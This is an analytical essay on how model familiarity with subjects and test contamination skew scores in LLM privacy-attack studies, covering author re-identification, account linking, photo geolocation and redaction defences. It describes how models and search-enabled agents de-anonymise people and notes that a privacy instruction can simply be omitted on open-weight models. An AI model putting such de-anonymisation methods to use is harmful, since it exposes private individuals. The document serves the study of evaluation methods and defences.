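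A stable score doesn't rule out contamination either. If people have started to mention their suburb more often, the newer comments are easier, which could offset the loss of memorized answers. If the same users wrote both sets, training on their other posts may help the model identify their home cities in both. The comparison then measures only the effect of training on the test comments themselves.

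## What an inference score means when the model knows some of the subjects

An evaluation on real people usually includes some the model already knows, even if all the texts are new. The score then averages over the people the model knows and those it doesn't, and its meaning depends on the size of each group.

Let *k* be the share of subjects the model knows, *a*₁ its accuracy on them, and *a*₀ its accuracy on everyone else. The overall score *A* is:

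*A* = *k*·*a*₁ + (1 − *k*)·*a*₀

Suppose researchers test author identification on users of a Melbourne traffic forum, and the model knows 60% of the sample. It correctly names 60% of the people it knows and 3% of the others, so its score is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 37%. The city council then wants to know what share of the residents who send it anonymous complaints could be named by the same model. If the model knows only 2% of them and its accuracy on each group stays the same, the answer is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4%. The score falls only because the model knows a smaller share of the people.

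Real gaps between the groups can be even larger. Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 five times on their Reddit comments. It named the right user in all five runs for 92.7% of the 96 comments by users it had rated most familiar, but for 0.4% of the 281 comments by users it had rated completely unfamiliar. Across all their sources, writers whom Claude Opus 5.5 had rated at least 1.5 out of 3 for familiarity wrote 45% of the texts, and those texts accounted for about 90% of its correct answers. These shares imply that *a*₁ was about 11 times *a*₀.

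When the model does not know most of the people, the result depends mainly on *a*₀, which is hard to measure precisely. Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it did not know and named none of the writers, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the council example, an *a*₀ of zero would give a score of 1.2% instead of 4%. The formula also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, but letters to a council may contain fewer clues than forum posts. Because familiarity is a matter of degree, researchers may also need more than two groups.

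For attribute inference, the gap is probably much smaller, because the text can reveal a stranger's city. If *a*₁ is 90% and *a*₀ is 75%, reducing *k* from 0.6 to 0.02 lowers the score only from 84% to 75%. For invented people, *k* is zero provided the model hasn't trained on the dataset, so GPT-4's 76% on SynthPAI directly estimates *a*₀ for that population.

### Guesses that require no knowledge of the person

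A model can also be right about a subject it learned nothing about in training by giving the most common answer. If 60% of the subjects are men, a program that always answers "man" scores 60%. Suppose a model learned about 30% of the subjects in training and gets their sex right every time, and is right about 70% of the others. It scores 79%, which is 19 points above the program. The subjects it learned about contribute 12 of those points (0.3 × 0.4) and the others contribute 7 (0.7 × 0.1). Most of the model's advantage over a constant guess therefore comes from the 30% it learned about in training.

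Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, used a stricter baseline to study models trained on tables of personal records rather than on text. The attacker knows most of a person's record, wants a missing field such as race, and can query a model trained on the full record. But someone without access to the model could also guess the missing field by learning from other records how the fields are related. Statisticians call this imputation, and here it selects the value *t* with the highest probability Pr[*t* | *v*], where *v* is the known fields. An attack that does no better than imputation gives no evidence that the model has revealed anything specific to that person.

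Always guessing the most common race was right for 78% of census records. Imputation was right for 82%. The best attack, which combined the imputation probabilities with the model's output, was right for 83%, so access to the model added only one percentage point. Two previously published attacks scored 65% and 6%, worse than always guessing the most common race.

Access to a model helped more when the attacker had little other data. In one test on Texas hospital records, each method picked the 100 patients it considered most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was correct for 62% of its picks, and an attack that examined the model's internal activity was correct for 64%. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%, because the model gave the attacker information about the population that so few records did not. Jayaraman and Evans found that people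 whose records were not in the training data faced the same risk.

This is still a privacy risk, but it needs a different remedy. Neither removing vulnerable records from the training data nor using differential privacy reduced the risk.

Inferring that a commuter who waits for a hook turn lives in Melbourne is imputation in this sense, because the model applies what it knows about a population to one member of it. In a language-model evaluation, *a*₀ measures how well this works, and *a*₁ − *a*₀ estimates how much knowledge of the particular person adds. That estimate is fair only if both groups' texts are equally revealing.

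### The margin of error

Comparing a model's accuracy on matched sets of old and new texts requires large sets. With 200 items in each set and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points. A fall from 55% to 48% would therefore be compatible with no contamination or with an effect as large as 17 points. Halving the margin requires 800 items in each set.

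The margin is wider if several items come from the same person. Suppose the 200 comments in each set come from 40 users with five comments each. If the model knows a user, it is likely to do well on all five, so the results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same user, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the margin grows to about ±17 points.

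Running the model again on the same comments doesn't solve this. In the five runs by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, although it gave the same name every time for only a third of the comments. We can't tell from this stability how much the score would change with a different sample of users.

### Showing that an attack is possible

How much contamination matters depends on the claim a score is meant to support. Researchers use privacy scores to argue that an attack is possible, that it works on people in general, that one model or method beats another, or that a defence works.

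A demonstration that an attack is possible can include people the model knows, and may even depend on them. *Man vs the machine* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) used 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities, written by participants in an earlier study. The anonymisation tool Textwash had replaced names, dates, places and other identifying details with tags. The redacted description of Mick Jagger still mentioned the lead singer of a rock band, famous for his dancing. GPT-3.5 named the right celebrity on its first guess for 72.6% of the descriptions. People who tried the task in the earlier study identified the right celebrity for 26.4%.

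Patsakis and Lykousas chose celebrities because GPT had probably trained on documents about them. Their result therefore supports the claim that a redacted text can be unsafe against a model that knows its subject. But *k* is close to 1 in this sample, so the score estimates *a*₁ and provides no information about *a*₀. The score is also based on only 20 people, despite the large number of texts.

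Contamination would undermine even this modest claim if the model had memorised the test file, because an attacker's real target would not appear in such a file with the answer attached. The file mixed up J.K. Rowling and Sam Smith in eight descriptions, and Patsakis and Lykousas noticed because GPT's answers disagreed with the labels. This is some evidence against memorisation, since a model reciting the file would have repeated its mistakes.

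### From exposed people to people in general

A claim about people in general needs a sample whose *k* is close to the population's, which few studies have. In AgentDoxx, for example, Wen and Li drew the 822 subjects from r/IAmA, a forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions, and kept only those who had linked to a working web page about themselves. They warn against reading the best set-ups' score of about 48% as an estimate for the population.

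They had earlier tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews about work that Anthropic had published in anonymised form. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the real interviews had no labels and the researchers could count only the matches they could verify. But the difference shows how far a score on people with a public profile can be from the result on a more ordinary group.

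Lermen and colleagues tried to calculate how their method for linking accounts would do in a more realistic population. In most of their tests, every user had a matching account to find. In reality, many people have none, and any match the attacker reports for them is false. If π is the share of users who have a match, the precision of the attack is:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

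TPR is the share of users with a match whom the attack links correctly, and FMR is the share of those users whom it links to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of users without a match for whom the attack reports one. The researchers estimated these rates on 5,000 Reddit users with a match and 5,000 without. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

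A test of this size can't support that conclusion. If one user in 10,000 has a match and the attack finds 9% of them, it makes nine correct links per million users. A precision of 90% then allows only one false link per million. The attack must have made no false links among the 5,000 users without a match, since even one would have pushed the estimated precision far below 90%. But zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true false-link rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate the precision would be about 1.5%. The attack may work well when matches are this rare, but showing that would take millions of test users.

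### Does it matter that the model remembers?

Lermen and colleagues argue that even if memorisation contributed to their results, the privacy implications would be the same. Many social media platforms are in the training data, so the threat would be smaller only for platforms outside it. Attackers can use the same models as researchers, along with everything those models have memorised.

This is a good reason to keep correct answers about known people, but not to apply the resulting percentage to everyone else. A patient whose doctor's notes have leaked, or an employee whose messages are on a company server, may have written almost nothing in public. For them, the relevant figure is *a*₀. If a study reports only the average, readers can't work out the risk to either group.

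The argument also has a weakness for people with a long public record. The Hacker News users in the main test had published links to their own LinkedIn profiles, and a model may have memorised those links. People trying to stay pseudonymous usually haven't published such a link, so an attacker can't benefit from the model's memory of it, although the model's memory of their old posts would still help. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who publish these links may be easier to identify than people who value their anonymity, and that their tests may overstate how many users an attacker could find.

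The group of known people also grows as models improve, so a low score for unfamiliar writers is reassuring only about the model the researchers tested.

### Stored knowledge and web search

A model that can search the web can also identify people about whom it has stored nothing. AgentDoxx helps separate what the model has stored from what it finds by searching, because Wen and Li recorded every search and its results. They checked whether the model searched for the subject's name before that name appeared in any search result. If it did, the name must have come from the model, and the search only tested it. Wen and Li call this corroboration. If the model searched for the name only after it had appeared in a result, they call it discovery.

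The open-weight model Kimi K3 correctly identified the subject by corroboration in 22.4% of all transcripts and by discovery in 19.1%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the two shares were equal at about 21%. In the two Gemini set-ups and in GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. All of these set-ups named between 47% and 48.3% of the subjects, so nearly identical scores can depend on stored knowledge to very different degrees.

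The researchers then reran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash without web search:

| How the model had identified the subject | Kimi K3, still correct | GLM-5.3 Flash, still correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corroboration | 81% | 80% |
| Discovery | 25% | 18% |

This supports the classification, though the two categories are not fully separate. The model could have named the subject anyway in about a fifth of the discoveries.

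Wen and Li estimate that a defence aimed only at web pages would not prevent about half of the successful identifications by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. A test without web search underestimates the risk from an attacker who has it. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, named only 2.8% of the subjects from stored knowledge.

### Comparing models and methods

In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare two systems that work out where a photo was taken. One is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The other is their agent, which gives the same model extra tools such as reverse image search. They reason that any contamination would affect both systems equally because both are evaluated on the same test, so the agent's advantage must come from its design.

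The formula shows when this is true. If system B has accuracies *b*₁ and *b*₀ on known and unknown items, its lead over system A is:

*k*·(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + (1 − *k*)·(*b*₀ − *a*₀)

Contamination cancels out only if B's lead is the same on known and unknown items. A tool that makes better use of exposed material would increase its lead only on known items.

GEO-Detective has such tools. Its 1,000 main test photos come from MP16-Pro, a collection of more than 4 million Flickr photos. The agent chooses its prompts and filters its search results using GeoCLIP, which matches images to locations. GeoCLIP was trained on MP-16, the larger collection from which MP16-Pro is drawn, so its training data probably included many of the test photos. The agent also reuses prompts developed on 3,000 other MP16-Pro photos, and its reverse image search could find the original photo with its caption. The model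 on its own has none of these advantages.

The agent's lead was already small. Averaged over all difficulty levels, OpenAI's o3 named the right country for about 52% of the photos on its own and 54% as part of the agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested 500 newer photos from California, which are much less likely to be contaminated. On these, the agent did better on difficult photos but slightly worse on some of the easier ones, which made up most of the set. The two sets of photos differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that contamination caused the earlier lead, but the argument that contamination could not have caused it fails.

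*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much exposure can change a ranking. It examines standard tests of photo geolocation, in which specialised methods train on a set of reference photos or search it for similar images. In one, OpenStreetView-5M, 98% of the test photos came from photographers who also had photos in the reference set. A photographer tends to use the same camera and visit the same regions, so a method can find the right place by recognising whose photo it is.

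The researchers made a new reference set that excluded photos by the test photographers. Having fewer photos could also lower accuracy, so they built a control set of the same size by removing photos at random. The table shows how often six of the methods named the right country on 5,000 test photos.

| Method | Uses the reference photos | Random photos removed | Test photographers removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
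| PLONK | yes | 73.7% | 46.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | yes | 70.4% | 42.4% |
| GeoRanker | yes | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| QuadTree classifier | yes | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Without the test photographers, the two general-purpose models ranked highest. The other methods' accuracy may have dropped partly because some regions no longer had any reference photos. But PLONK's accuracy fell by 25 points on test photos from regions that still had reference photos, almost as much as the 27 points it fell on the larger set of photos used for this check.

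On a second test, YFCC4k, GeoRanker located photos to within one kilometre more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash when the photographer was in GeoRanker's database, leading by 6.35 percentage points. When the photographer was absent, it trailed by 9.47 points. GeoRanker would therefore beat Gemini only if *k*, the share of known photographers, were above about 0.60. On the whole test, scored in the published style, GeoRanker led by 8.3 points, but nearly all of that lead came from 467 test photos that were themselves in the database.

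Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual rankings understate the privacy risk from general-purpose models. This is plausible, but their correction covers only the reference photos. Google and OpenAI may have trained their models on the same Flickr photos, and outsiders cannot remove a photographer's work from that training data. These models' lead on the corrected tests could therefore come partly from recall.

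### Testing a defence

Contamination can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Suppose rewriting a text cuts a model's accuracy on writers it knows from 60% to 30%, and the model never names writers it doesn't know. If 90% of the writers in a test are known, the score falls from 54% to 27%. If only 10% are known, it falls from 6% to 3%. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the rewritten texts are safe, even though a known writer still has a 30% chance of being named.

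Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested redaction on two different groups, one of which was people with long Wikipedia articles. The researchers paraphrased the articles, masked the names and gave models the first 1,000 characters. With five guesses, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of the people. It scored 65% on a stricter measure that gives more weight to surnames. Part of a name is easy to guess by luck, so the researchers also scored random names and common names as guesses. Some of the weaker models did worse than these.

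The other group consisted of people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's highest court, and the models re-identified one of them. The models had almost certainly trained on material about the people in Wikipedia, while many of the people in the rulings may never have appeared in the news. The results therefore don't show that the court's anonymisation works or that masking names on Wikipedia doesn't.

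The test on the rulings was also weak. The two models that identified the one person had only 561 million parameters each. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only 50 rulings, and it declined to guess. They also had no labels of their own and relied on the court to check a limited number of plausible answers.

A smaller experiment suggests that the score was low partly because the models lacked relevant knowledge. The researchers found seven rulings in which they could identify the person by hand from newspaper articles. Given only the rulings, no model named any of these people. When a search tool supplied passages from a collection that included the relevant articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, although it gave the full name only once. The anonymised rulings therefore contained enough clues. These seven cases were unusually easy to trace, so they don't show how many of the other rulings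 are at risk.

The celebrity descriptions have the opposite problem. Patsakis and Lykousas also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the original descriptions to remove identifying information. On its first guess, GPT-3.5 then named the right celebrity for 67.5% of its own rewrites and 72.6% of the Textwash versions. Both defences look nearly useless when tested on celebrities, because even a vague description of a kind, award-winning singer-songwriter who went to school with other famous people narrows the candidates to a few celebrities. An equally vague description of an unknown person could fit thousands.

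Wen and Li tested defences on 143 AgentDoxx transcripts. They chose only transcripts whose subject at least one model had already named, so the percentages in the table are much higher than those for the full set.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | GPT-4.1 Mini, with search | Kimi K3, with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.2% | 42.0% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar details masked | 5.6% | 26.6% | 85.3% |
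| Masked, then paraphrased | 4.9% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 5.6% | 15.4% | 56.6% |
| Model instructed to protect privacy | 6.3% | 38.5% | 7.0% |

Masking halves the risk against GPT-4.1 Mini without search, leaving about one subject in eighteen exposed, but barely helps against Kimi K3 with search. False details worked better, though several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still gave the right name. A defence therefore needs testing against a model that can identify the subjects when the defence is absent, even if most people in the population are harder to identify.

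The privacy instruction lowered Kimi K3's score the most, but it didn't make the subjects harder to find. Across all the models, 37% of the answers that withheld a name came after the model had retrieved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named no one under this instruction, yet its search results included the subject's name in 62% of the transcripts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can leave the instruction out.
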